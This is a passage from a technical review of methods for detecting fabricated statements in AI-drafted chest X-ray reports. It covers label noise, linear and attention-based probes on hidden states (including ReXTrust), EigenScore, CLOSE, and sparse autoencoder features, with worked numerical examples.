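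Comparisons with earlier exams also make statements hard to label. If the radiologist wrote only that the heart is "unchanged", the reference report doesn't show whether it is normal or enlarged. Zhang's group reduced this problem by choosing 508 studies whose reports rarely mention earlier exams. Hardy and colleagues took their studies from the same MIMIC-CXR test set but describe no such filter. Earlier exams are common in that test set, so Hardy's labels probably contain more errors of this kind.

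Radiologists also differ in what they consider an error. In the *RadRef* study, two radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports, and the reliability of a single reader's count was only 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In Corbière and colleagues' set of CT reports, agreement between radiologists (Kendall's tau) was 0.69 for the total number of errors but 0.40 for significant ones. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) found moderate agreement among four expert annotators, somewhat lower for factual accuracy than for completeness.

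Finally, the language model makes mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues had three clinicians label 547 sentences by comparing them with the reference reports, and GPT-4 agreed with them on 84%:

| | Clinicians: supported | Clinicians: fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: supported | 279 | 47 |
| GPT-4: fabricated | 42 | 179 |

Of the 221 sentences that GPT-4 labelled as fabricated, clinicians considered 42 (19%) to be supported. Of the 326 that it labelled as supported, they considered 47 (14%) to be fabricated. The clinicians also worked from the reference reports, so these numbers do not include errors in the references. Hardy's group cites this check as evidence for its own labels. The clinician in its study reviewed the severity grades but not the fabrication labels.

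### The ceiling on measured performance

Label errors make a good detector look worse than it is. A detector that flagged exactly the sentences the clinicians considered fabricated would flag 226 sentences, but 47 of them would count as false alarms under GPT-4's labels. Its measured precision would be 79% instead of 100%.

We can work out the effect on AUROC in the same way. Let *a* be the share of "fabricated" labels that are wrong and *b* the share of "supported" labels that are wrong. If the errors are random, meaning that they have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then

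measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* = 0.19 and *b* = 0.14, the last factor is about 0.67. A perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.83. Detectors with true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 would have measured AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.70, so the noise shrinks the difference between them and makes it harder to tell which is better.

Hardy and colleagues nevertheless report an AUROC of 0.875, which is above this ceiling. This may be because their labels are more accurate than Zhang's, since they used a newer model and split sentences into single claims. Another possible explanation is that the labelling errors are not random. Radiologists regularly leave out certain minor findings, such as degenerative changes in the spine, so true statements about them are often labelled "fabricated". A probe trained on these labels can learn to flag such statements whether or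 not the X-ray shows the finding. The test labels contain the same errors, so flagging these statements would raise the probe's AUROC.

Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't tell from the published numbers how much each contributes. If the second is partly right, some of the measured performance comes from predicting what radiologists write rather than what the model invented. Zhang's group acknowledges a related risk in its own work. GPT-4 both produced the labels and did the comparisons inside the detector, so mistakes common to both steps could inflate the results.

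### Labels from the image

One way to label findings without a reference report is to use another model to check them against the X-ray. *RadRef* does this for 69 findings. MedGemma-27B answers two opposite questions about each finding, whether it is present and whether the chest is free of it. The method averages the probability of "yes" to the first question with the probability of "no" to the second, so a model that answers yes to everything scores near 0.5. A second model, RadVLM-7B, describes the X-ray five times without being asked about specific findings. Each finding's final score is either the average from the questions or the share of descriptions that mention it, whichever is higher. The method counts a finding in the draft as false if its score is below 0.25.

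In one example, MAIRA-2 wrote that the patient's mediastinum (the central part of the chest) was persistently widened. The estimated probability was 0.36, which is low, but not low enough for the statement to count as a false finding. The cutoff makes the count conservative and gives many pairs of reports the same count. When the counts differed on the ReXVal reports, the method ranked the report with fewer false findings higher in 86.7% of pairs. On model drafts, the figures were only 53.4% and 61.7% for the two radiologists.

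The labels also depend heavily on the model that reads the image. For findings that a candidate report asserted but the reference denied, the average probability was 0.30 with MedGemma-27B and 0.75 with the smaller MedGemma-4B, so the smaller model would have labelled most of them as supported. The method does not check a finding's side, severity or change over time. The model reading the image may also make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the draft, especially if the training data for both included MIMIC-CXR.

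Labels from radiologists remain the better test, and several sets are now available or planned:

| Test set | Reports | What radiologists recorded | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 real reports on other patients | Number of errors in six categories | Reference report |
| RadEvalExpert | 624 drafts from three models | Significant and insignificant errors | Reference report |
| RadPref | 200 candidate reports | Rating from 1 to 5, and errors | Reference report |
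| MetricEval-BodyCT | 300 CT reports with inserted errors | Category, significance and line of each error | Reference report |
| *RadRef* reader study | 100 model drafts and 100 radiologists' reports | False and missing findings | X-ray |
| CLARITY | 970 drafts from MedGemma-27B | Accuracy and relevance in 12 categories | X-ray |

Labels made from the image still depend on the labelling instructions. In the *RadRef* reader study, the radiologists recorded a finding on the wrong side as an omission and ignored all comparisons with earlier exams. A statement that an abnormal structure was normal counted as a false finding, so not all of the false findings are invented disease.

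CLARITY, the dataset from Kontogeorgis and colleagues, looks the most useful for testing a probe. They plan to release the drafts and annotations after publication. Lawal and colleagues have already extracted hidden states from MedGemma-27B for their endoscopy benchmark. Researchers could run the CLARITY drafts through the model again and check a probe's scores against what radiologists saw on the X-ray. They would first need to match each statement to one of the 12 categories, because the radiologists judged categories such as "pleural effusion" and "heart silhouette" rather than individual sentences.

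## Training a probe on hidden states

The simplest probe is a weighted sum. Call the hidden state *h*, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in a model such as MAIRA-2. The probe has one weight for each number and one constant, *b*. The score is

*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The sigmoid function σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. A sum of zero becomes 0.5, and larger sums give scores closer to 1. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses this kind of probe as a baseline for detecting wrong answers to medical and other questions. Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, so adding the probe does not change what the drafting model writes.

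### A probe worked by hand

Suppose that hidden states had only three numbers and that we had four labelled statements:

| Statement | Label | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| There is a left pleural effusion | Fabricated | (2, 0, 1) |
| There is consolidation in the right lower lobe | Fabricated | (5, 3, 0) |
| The heart size is normal | Supported | (0, 0, 0) |
| There is mild pulmonary edema | Supported | (3, 3, 1) |

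The average hidden state is (3.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the fabricated statements and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the supported ones. We could use the difference between these averages, (2, 0, 0), as the weights. The fabricated statements then get sums of 4 and 10, and the supported ones get 0 and 6. The true statement about edema outranks the invented effusion, so the AUROC is 3/4.

The mistake comes from the second number, which is unrelated to the label. The first number tends to be high whenever the second is, and subtracting the second number removes this shared variation. With weights of (2, −2, 0) and a constant of −2, both fabricated statements get a sum of 2 and both supported ones get −2. The sigmoid turns these into scores of 0.88 and 0.12, and the AUROC is 1. A new statement with the hidden state (3, 1.5, 2) would get a sum of 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 and a score of 0.73.

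Logistic regression finds the weights by minimizing a loss, which is −log *p* for a fabricated statement and −log(1 − *p*) for a supported one. In the example, each statement contributes a loss of 0.13. Doubling the weights and the constant would cut that to 0.02 without changing the ranking, so minimizing the loss alone favors ever larger weights. Real probes have thousands of weights and often only a few thousand statements to learn from, so they can easily fit chance patterns in the training set. Researchers therefore usually add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, called L2 regularization.

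### How complex the classifier should be

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the two toy detectors at full size. They used three language models with seven to eight billion parameters and three datasets of correct and hallucinated text, none of them medical. The AUROCs are averages over the nine combinations, each at its best layer:

| Detector | AUROC |
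|---|---|
| Difference between the two averages | 0.834 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the difference between the averages | 0.499 |

The difference between the averages, called the mean shift, is a single direction that accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states but 74% of the best probe's advantage over guessing. Most of the remaining advantage seems to come from corrections like the one in the toy example.

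The result in the last row follows from the arithmetic, though Lee and colleagues treat it as evidence that detection depends on this direction. In the toy example, removing the direction means setting the first number to zero, which gives both groups the same average, (0, 1.5, 0.5). When two groups have the same average, logistic regression minimizes its loss by setting every weight to zero, so it can only guess, even if the groups differ in other ways. The comparison with a small neural network is more informative, because the network could have used patterns that leave the averages equal. It came within 0.002 of the penalized logistic regression in all nine combinations.

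These numbers come from models reading correct and hallucinated text supplied by the datasets, not text they had written themselves. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction learned from supplied answers to model-written answers in a pilot with 817 examples, the AUROC dropped to 0.477, no better than guessing. The directions from different datasets were also nearly at right angles. A probe for clinical drafts should therefore learn from the drafting model's own statements. Reports with deliberately inserted errors, such as those in *ReXErr-V1*, are easier to label, but a probe trained on them may learn the wrong direction.

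Lee and colleagues ruled out length as an explanation, but true and false supplied answers can also differ in wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested a score based only on word overlap between the answer texts. The score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a collection that also supplied one of Lee and colleagues' datasets, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which both studies used. Some of the 0.952 may therefore reflect how people and models phrase false answers.

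Other researchers find more use for complex classifiers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns when they score single tokens in free-form text. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) trained probes to mark hallucinated words in answers about everyday images. Replacing the linear classifier with a two-layer network helped only slightly, while adding the hidden states of the image tokens to the probe's input helped much more. Their final probes differed in design but scored similarly, which suggested to them that performance depends more on the hidden states than on the classifier.

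The number of labelled examples also limits how complex a probe can be. In Lee and colleagues' tests, compressing the hidden state to three numbers worked better than using all of it with 200 or fewer examples, but the full linear probe was better with 500 or more.

### Which layer to read

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of classifier. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, penalized logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer. The best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Neighboring layers were almost as good, and averaging the probes from the five best layers raised the AUROC only to 0.954.

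The best depth varies between studies. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) found a peak about 40–60% of the way through the decoder for vision-language models describing everyday images. Mrykhin and Malykh found later peaks, typically at 68–89%, in Qwen3 models answering questions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% depth and 0.898 at 85%. A common explanation is that early layers have not yet combined enough context, while the final layers specialize in choosing the next token.

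A developer can choose the layer by cross-validation. This means dividing the training statements into, say, five parts, training on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until each part has been scored. Choosing the layer that does best on the test statements would make the reported AUROC too high.

### Which tokens to read

A statement such as "there is a left pleural effusion" has several tokens, each with its own hidden state, but the probe must give the whole statement a single score. One option is to use only the last token's hidden state, since the decoder has processed the whole statement by then. Another is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens.

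*Grounding Probes* (2026) compares these options with four "observer" models, which read text that another model wrote. Mean pooling gave AUROCs of 0.733 to 0.803 at the selected layers. Reading only the second-to-last token gave 0.632 to 0.703. The last token before the response gave about 0.52.

Averaging across tokens can dilute a strong signal from one token, such as "left" in "there is a small left pleural effusion" if only the side is wrong. Max pooling keeps the highest value of each feature across the tokens. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), max pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 points on a 100-point AUROC scale. Those tests used question answering, so the size of the gain may differ for radiology statements. A developer can also score smaller units of text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities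 in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that score each name, date or other entity in a long answer.

Some probes give a score before the model has written anything. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, reached AUROCs of up to 0.93 this way with vision-language models. Their probes read the model that was about to answer, and its hidden states may reflect how difficult the image or question is for it. The AUROC in *Grounding Probes* was 0.52 because those probes read a separate observer model, whose hidden states contain no information about the other model's response until it has read it. For clinical drafts, an early score could warn that an X-ray is likely to lead to fabricated findings, but it could not identify which statement is fabricated, because every statement in the report would get the same score.

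A statement extracted from a report may not appear in the draft as an unbroken run of tokens. For example, when researchers split "no evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" into three statements, the words "no evidence of pleural effusion" are not consecutive in the original. A developer could pool the hidden states of the shared opening words with those of each finding, or run the model again on the rewritten statement. The second option produces hidden states for text the model did not write, and Lee and colleagues' pilot suggests that this difference can matter.

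A probe can use hidden states from a model other than the one that wrote the draft. Mrykhin and Malykh tested probes on general-knowledge answers written by other models. Each probe generally did best on its own model's answers, but for a given set of answers, the probe on the largest model usually did best. A hospital that receives only text from a closed product could therefore pass the X-ray and the draft through an open model and probe that model's hidden states. The evidence comes from text-only tasks, and it is unclear how well this approach would work with medical images.

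### ReXTrust: a probe for radiology drafts

ReXTrust, the detector that Hardy and colleagues built, scores statements from MedVersa, a vision-language model for medical images. It is larger than a linear probe and works in five steps:

1. It takes the layer-16 hidden state of every token in the statement. Each one has 4,096 numbers.
2. A trained linear layer compresses each hidden state to 1,024 numbers and adds a code for the token's position.
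3. A self-attention module mixes information between the tokens. It computes three vectors for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives. Eight "heads" do this in parallel with 128 numbers each, so the vector for "left" can take in information from "effusion".
4. Mean pooling averages the results over the statement.
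5. Another linear layer and a sigmoid produce a risk score between 0 and 1.

By this description, ReXTrust has about 8.4 million weights, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe on the same hidden states.

Hardy and colleagues took both their training and test studies from the MIMIC-CXR test set. This was probably sensible, because a drafting model may make fewer or different errors on images it was trained on. They used 1,923 studies from 231 patients for training and 424 studies from 58 other patients for testing. Splitting by patient matters because one person's X-rays and reports often resemble each other, so a probe could score higher on patients who were also in its training data.

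During training, a sampler drew fabricated and supported statements about equally often. The researchers trained five versions of the network by cross-validation and averaged their weights to get the final one. They also tried hidden states from every layer and found that performance levelled off near layer 16, halfway through the decoder.

The table shows the results on the test patients, with 95% confidence intervals for the AUROC:

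| Detector | What it uses | Trained on fabrication labels | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | Yes | 0.875 (0.862–0.888) | 0.831 |
| ReXTrust without attention | Hidden states | Yes | 0.868 (0.856–0.881) | 0.819 |
| RadFlag | Agreement between sampled drafts | No | 0.800 (0.784–0.815) | 0.743 |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | No | 0.736 (0.717–0.755) | 0.685 |
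| UniHD | External image tools | No | 0.657 (0.640–0.673) | 0.571 |
| CCP | Token probabilities | No | 0.654 (0.633–0.673) | 0.569 |
| EigenScore | Hidden states of sampled drafts | No | 0.603 (0.582–0.625) | 0.529 |

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) is meant to measure only uncertainty about meaning, not wording. UniHD was designed for everyday images, and Hardy and colleagues replaced its object detector with chest X-ray models.

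ReXTrust did better than any method that did not use labels. On statements that GPT-4o graded as clinically significant, which include routine denials, its AUROC was 0.896 (0.882–0.909).

The case for the attention module is weaker. Hardy and colleagues conclude that ReXTrust benefits from modelling relationships between tokens, but removing the module lowered the AUROC by only 0.007, and the confidence intervals overlap. The decoder has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each hidden state, which may leave the module little to add. The comparison also lacks a plain linear probe, which might have done almost as well. The intervals may also be too narrow. The test set has only 58 patients, and if the researchers resampled individual statements, they ignored the similarity between statements about the same patient.

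Combining ReXTrust (weight 0.8) with RadFlag (weight 0.2) raised the AUROC to 0.882. The gain is again small, but it suggests that agreement between drafts adds a little information that ReXTrust doesn't capture. The design also worked outside radiology when Lawal and colleagues retrained it on endoscopy answers from five models, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.93.

### Where ReXTrust is weak

Hardy and colleagues also calculated F1 scores for clinically relevant statements that contain certain keywords:

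| Keyword | F1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.82–0.98 |
| Edema | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Consolidation | 0.70 | 0.59–0.80 |
| Right | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Left | 0.66 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.62 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Atelectasis | 0.60 | 0.45–0.75 |
| Tube | 0.58 | 0.40–0.73 |

These scores cover only high-confidence cases. For each keyword, the researchers kept only the quarter of statements with the highest risk scores and the quarter with the lowest. Performance on all statements is probably worse.

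The scores are also "micro-averaged". For a yes-or-no decision, an F1 score that pools both labels equals accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. The published figures fit this reading. For example, the unrounded score for pneumothorax, 0.6193, equals 109 correct decisions out of 176, and the score for tubes equals 23 out of 40. If the scores are accuracies, ReXTrust was wrong about 38% of the pneumothorax statements on which it was most confident, which is a serious weakness for such an urgent finding.

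The selection of cases may explain part of the problem. Most statements about pneumothorax in chest X-ray reports are denials, and most denials are true. Suppose only 10% of these statements were fabricated and the researchers counted the whole top quarter as flagged. Even a perfect detector would then be right about only 40% of the top quarter and all of the bottom quarter, for an accuracy of 70% across the two. Hardy and colleagues do not give the share of fabricated statements for each keyword, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

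Alternatively, the hidden states may contain too little information about pneumothorax. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that predict whether an X-ray shows a pneumothorax, rather than whether a statement about it is true. On one dataset, the probe for a model called Lingshu had an AUROC of 0.786. This fell to 0.598 when the only positive cases were patients without a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition, so the probe had partly detected the treatment. On another dataset, which the researchers consider the decisive test, the AUROC was 0.851 for Lingshu but only 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, so the amount of information varies between models. Hardy and colleagues did not run this test on MedVersa.

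A probe could also get many labels right just by recognizing the word "no", because the labelling rules count a finding that the reference report omits as fabricated if the generated report asserts it and as supported if the generated report denies it. ReXTrust's four published examples fit this pattern, though four are too few to establish it. ReXTrust gave high scores to two fabricated positive statements, a small right pneumothorax (0.89) and a breathing tube 2.5 cm above the carina, where the windpipe divides (0.96). It gave low scores to both a true denial of pneumothorax (0.01) and a false denial of consolidation (0.08).

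The attention weights do not show whether this happened. Hardy and colleagues present them as a way for clinicians to understand a score, but the weights were highest on "pneumothorax" both when ReXTrust flagged a statement and when it passed one. The weights show which words influenced the score but do not explain why it was high or low.

### EigenScore and the value of labels

EigenScore also uses hidden states, but it had the lowest AUROC in Hardy and colleagues' comparison. Chen, Liu and colleagues designed it for question answering (*INSIDE*, 2024). It relies on the idea that a model's repeated answers to a question will vary more if the model hasn't learned the answer.

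The method samples ten answers to the same question and takes the hidden state of the last token of each answer at the middle layer. It then builds a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, which records how the ten hidden states vary together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ₁₀, describe how much the answers spread out in different directions. The score is the average of their logarithms:

EigenScore = (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ₁₀) / 10

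Chen and colleagues add 0.001 to each eigenvalue so that the logarithm is defined even when the answers are identical. If the answers are nearly the same, one eigenvalue might be 1 and the other nine 0.001, which gives a score of −6.2. If the same total variation is spread evenly, all ten are about 0.1 and the score is −2.3. A higher score means more disagreement among the answers and a greater risk of hallucination.

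EigenScore uses no labels marking which statements are fabricated, so it can only measure disagreement between samples. It will miss an invented finding that the model repeats in every sample. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by limiting extreme activations, which they associate with overconfident answers. The method probably also suits short answers better than reports, because ten sampled drafts of a report may contain different statements in a different order.

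The gap between 0.603 and 0.875 suggests that labels explain much of ReXTrust's advantage. Access to hidden states is not enough, since token entropy, which doesn't use them, did better than EigenScore. But ReXTrust also differs from EigenScore in reading a statement's own tokens rather than comparing several drafts. A cleaner test would train the same classifier with the same labels on token probabilities, or on the words of each statement alone. If a text-only classifier came close to 0.875, the hidden states would be adding little.

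Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on text-only tasks and provide broader evidence that labels matter. On HaluBench, whose answers they describe as freely generated, two labelled probes reached an AUROC of about 0.91, while the methods that read hidden states without labels stayed near 0.5. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to retrieved documents, every method, including the labelled probes, scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

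This failure is worrying because RAGTruth is closer to checking a report against an X-ray. However, the study used only 500 RAGTruth examples, 400 of them for training, and one of its probes had 49,164 inputs. *Grounding Probes* trained probes on 15,090 RAGTruth examples with human labels, and they reached 0.879 to 0.894. The two studies differ in other ways, but too few labels could explain much of the failure.

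Labelled probes can also use internals other than hidden states. *MAGIC* (2026) applies logistic regression to measures of how unevenly a medical model spreads its attention. On radiology questions, the AUROC was 0.72 for LLaVA-Med and 0.69 for MedGemma-4B, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 on pathology and endoscopy questions. The labels came from the GREEN metric, so its errors affect these results.

A probe may learn patterns from its labels that have little to do with the image. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, on everyday images, white-box methods had an advantage mainly on hallucinations that come from language habits.

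### Training without labels

Wang and Lai tried to get most of the benefit of a labelled probe without human labels. Their system, CLOSE, checks each object that a vision-language model mentions in a caption. It begins with four warning signs in the hidden states:

- **Little dependence on the image:** the hidden state barely changes when a plain gray image replaces the real one.
- **Novelty:** the hidden state is unlike those of earlier object mentions.
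- **Visual drift:** the hidden states contain less image-related content than they did before the caption began.
- **Hesitation:** a late layer spreads its probability over many possible next words.

The system ranks all mentions by each sign and adds up the ranks. It labels the most suspicious 12.5% as hallucinated and the least suspicious 50% as real, and discards the rest. It then trains a linear probe on these provisional labels. Over ten more rounds, it combines the probe's ranking with the original signs, updates the labels and retrains. The process can start with 100 to 200 unlabelled images.

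The resulting probe reached 90–94% of the performance of a probe trained on real labels. These percentages may overstate how close the two probes are, because if they compare AUROCs, guessing would achieve more than half of the labelled probe's score. For a labelled probe with an AUROC of 0.95, the range would correspond to 0.86–0.89, or 79–87% of its advantage over guessing. CLOSE also relies on some labels, because Wang and Lai used 1,160 annotated images to decide which layers to read.

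A simpler method did better than the probe. Wang and Lai showed the model the image again, asked "Is there a *X* in this image?" and used the probability of "yes" as the score. On two models and two datasets, this method had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for the probe. Combining the two scores gave about 0.95 to 0.97. The probe was most useful for hallucinated objects that the model confidently confirmed when asked.

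CLOSE would need changes before it could check radiology drafts. It scores only whether a mentioned object is present, so it would not catch an effusion on the wrong side or with the wrong severity. It also cannot check denials, which make up much of a normal chest X-ray report. Asking the model directly may also work less well, because a detector that relied on a model like Qwen2-VL, which denied most of the real findings in *HalluCXR*, would flag many true statements.

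## Using sparse autoencoder features as detectors

A probe such as ReXTrust gives each statement a risk score but no reason for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits each hidden state into features that researchers can try to name. If the names are accurate, a detector built on these features could give a clinician a reason for each flag.

No published study appears to score SAE features as statement-level detectors on clinical reports. The evidence comes from dictionaries built for radiology models and from detectors for other kinds of text.

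### How an SAE learns its features

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than a hidden state has numbers, so each number is involved in several unrelated concepts. An SAE tries to separate them. Its encoder measures how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the strongest ones. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), which examines models that look for hazards on construction sites, uses a common version:

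*z* = TopK(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *a*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the hidden state and *z* is the list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the *k* highest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix *D* is one feature's direction, and *ĥ* is the rebuilt hidden state. Training adjusts the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *a* and *c* to minimize the squared difference between *h* and *ĥ*.

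Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the dictionary had three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero and *k* is 1. For the hidden state (3, 4), the encoder gives A a value of 3, B a value of 4 and C a value of 5. It keeps only C, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. For (3, 1), the values are 3, 1 and 2.6. The encoder keeps only A, so the rebuilt state is (3, 0) and the loss is 1. If hidden states like (3, 1) are common, training will turn one direction toward them.

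Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Training optimizes their features to reconstruct hidden states, not to separate fabricated statements from supported ones.

### The MAIRA-2 dictionary

Bouzid and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 15 of MAIRA-2, using 34.7 million hidden states from MIMIC-CXR samples. The dictionary has 16,384 features, four for each number in the hidden state, and an average of 256 are active on each token. They used a Matryoshka SAE, which rebuilds the hidden state several times using progressively larger parts of the dictionary. This encourages it to learn both broad and narrow concepts. The text in the MIMIC-CXR samples included radiologists' findings rather than MAIRA-2's drafts, so the dictionary may lack features that matter mainly when the model fabricates findings.

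GPT-4o named each feature from 25 text examples that activated it strongly and 25 that did not activate it at all, describing what the activating examples had in common. To test the description, a language model used it to predict which of 200 other examples would activate the feature. The F1 score of these predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Scores slightly above 0.5 do not mean much either, because a language model that answered "yes" every time on a balanced set would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too broad. The test also used only strong activations as positive examples, and a feature's meaning may be less clear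 when it is weakly active.

| What the feature responds to, according to GPT-4o | F1 |
|---|---|
| Placement or removal of a chest tube | 0.96 |
| "However" before a possible problem | 0.93 |
| A twisted or calcified aorta | 0.89 |
| Telephoning someone about a finding | 0.86 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.84 |
| Comparison of current and prior imaging (17 features) | 0.50 |
| An enlarged heart, often with changes in the lung's blood vessels | 0.43 |
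| Comparison of current findings with prior studies (6 features) | 0.40 |

The telephone feature could be useful almost as it is. MAIRA-2 receives no information about whether anyone made a call, so any call mentioned in a draft is almost certainly fabricated. However, a search for the word "telephone" would probably work just as well. Fabricated comparisons are more common, but 23 features related to them have nearly the same vague description, and none of their scores are better than chance.

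Even among the 61 features with scores above 0.85, there were seven apparent repetitions, including two features for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the muscle below the lungs). Bouzid and colleagues had mixed results when they used features to steer MAIRA-2, which is another reason not to assume that the features' names are accurate.

### Reports composed from image features

An SAE can also split up the output of an image encoder. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAE-Rad, a system that uses this approach to write whole reports. It starts with an encoder called Rad-DINO, which summarizes an X-ray in a single vector. The researchers trained an SAE with 49,152 features on these vectors from 239,931 MIMIC-CXR images.

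Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each feature by reading the radiologists' reports for the X-rays that activated the feature most strongly and describing what the reports shared. For a new X-ray, the system lists the features whose strength exceeds a threshold, and Claude combines their descriptions into a report, so no language model has to be trained on X-rays.

| System | RadFact F1 | CheXbert F1, average over 14 categories | BLEU-4 |
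|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the most similar training X-ray | 30.0 | 25.5 | 3.1 |
| CheXagent | 36.9 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| SAE-Rad | 37.2 | 34.3 | 1.9 |
| MAIRA-2 (published figures) | 50.4 | 41.6 | 23.1 |

On RadFact, SAE-Rad scored about the same as CheXagent, a radiology model trained on 1.1 million scans, and it scored much higher on CheXbert's categories. Its low BLEU score is unsurprising because it never learned the radiologists' writing style. A radiologist who reviewed 165 sentences from 30 reports made 7% fewer edits to SAE-Rad's sentences than to the other systems' and found significant errors in them at almost half the rate. This review is encouraging, but it had only one reader and a small sample.

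RadFact precision, the share of generated statements that the reference report supports, matters more for detection. In tests of different inputs and dictionary sizes, the 49,152-feature version scored 36–39%. Some of the unsupported statements were true, such as one about a dialysis catheter that the radiologist had not mentioned. Even so, a description attached to an active feature is far from proof that the finding is present.

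### A classifier on feature strengths

One way to build a detector is to train a small classifier on feature strengths, using the same kind of fabrication labels that a plain probe needs. In the closest clinical work, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained SAEs on three radiology models and screened the features against GREEN error counts in order to steer the models. Each count covers a whole report, so this screening cannot show whether a feature identifies the false statement.

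Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a working detector of this kind for answers that a language model writes from supplied passages. The task resembles checking a draft against an X-ray, except that the source is text. Their detector, RAGLens, records the highest strength each feature reaches in the answer and keeps the features that are most informative about the label. It then learns a separate curve *f* for each feature and adds up the results:

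log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the answer contains a hallucination. Because the terms are added together, a developer can list how much each feature contributed. Suppose a detector like this gave the statement "there is a small left pleural effusion" a starting value of −1.5. A feature for stock phrases adds 1.8, a feature for small effusions adds 0.9 and a feature for well-supported findings subtracts 0.2. The total is 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. A plain probe might also give 0.73, but it would not show a clinician that stock wording was the main reason. In a radiology model called RadVLM, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found features that respond to repeated phrases and to template language for normal reports.

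Some of the features RAGLens uses are sensible grounds for its predictions. One feature in Llama-3.1-8B responded to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the passages gave no age, and raised the predicted risk of hallucination. Another responded to prominent words that the passages supported, and lowered the predicted risk. Xiong and colleagues also had a model revise its answers after either a plain warning or one that marked the suspect words. In a sample of 45 answers, the annotators' hallucination rates correspond to 32 hallucinated answers before revision, 28 after the plain warning and 25 after the warning with marked words. Marking the words may help, but a difference of three answers could be chance.

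The detector reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 on two datasets with Llama-2 models, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for SAPLMA, an existing probe on hidden states. It transferred less well to new tasks. With the 7B model, a version trained on question answering had an AUROC of 0.88 on that task but 0.66 on text written from structured data. A version trained on the structured-data task scored 0.54 on summaries, so a radiology detector would almost certainly need labeled radiology data.

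Training a new dictionary may not be necessary. *PSF-Med* (2026) applied an existing dictionary for Google's Gemma models to layer 17 of MedGemma-4B. About 77 features were active on each token, and the reconstructed hidden states missed only 0.54% of the variance. A first experiment on clinical drafts would therefore take fairly little compute, although good reconstruction does not guarantee useful features.

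Feature selection also needs care, because some of the 16,384 candidates will match the labels by chance. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) reduced 131,072 features to 100 before training a sparse logistic regression on general-knowledge answers. They ranked features by how much each raised the score of the wrong word relative to the correct one. In radiology, this ranking could find features that push "left" above "right" when an effusion is on the right. It would be harder to apply to a wholly invented finding, because no single word is the correct replacement. The method beat existing detectors on HaluEval, but Hussain and Kantarcioglu's word-overlap score also did very well there, so the result may be weak evidence that the method detects fabrication.

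### When a feature follows the word

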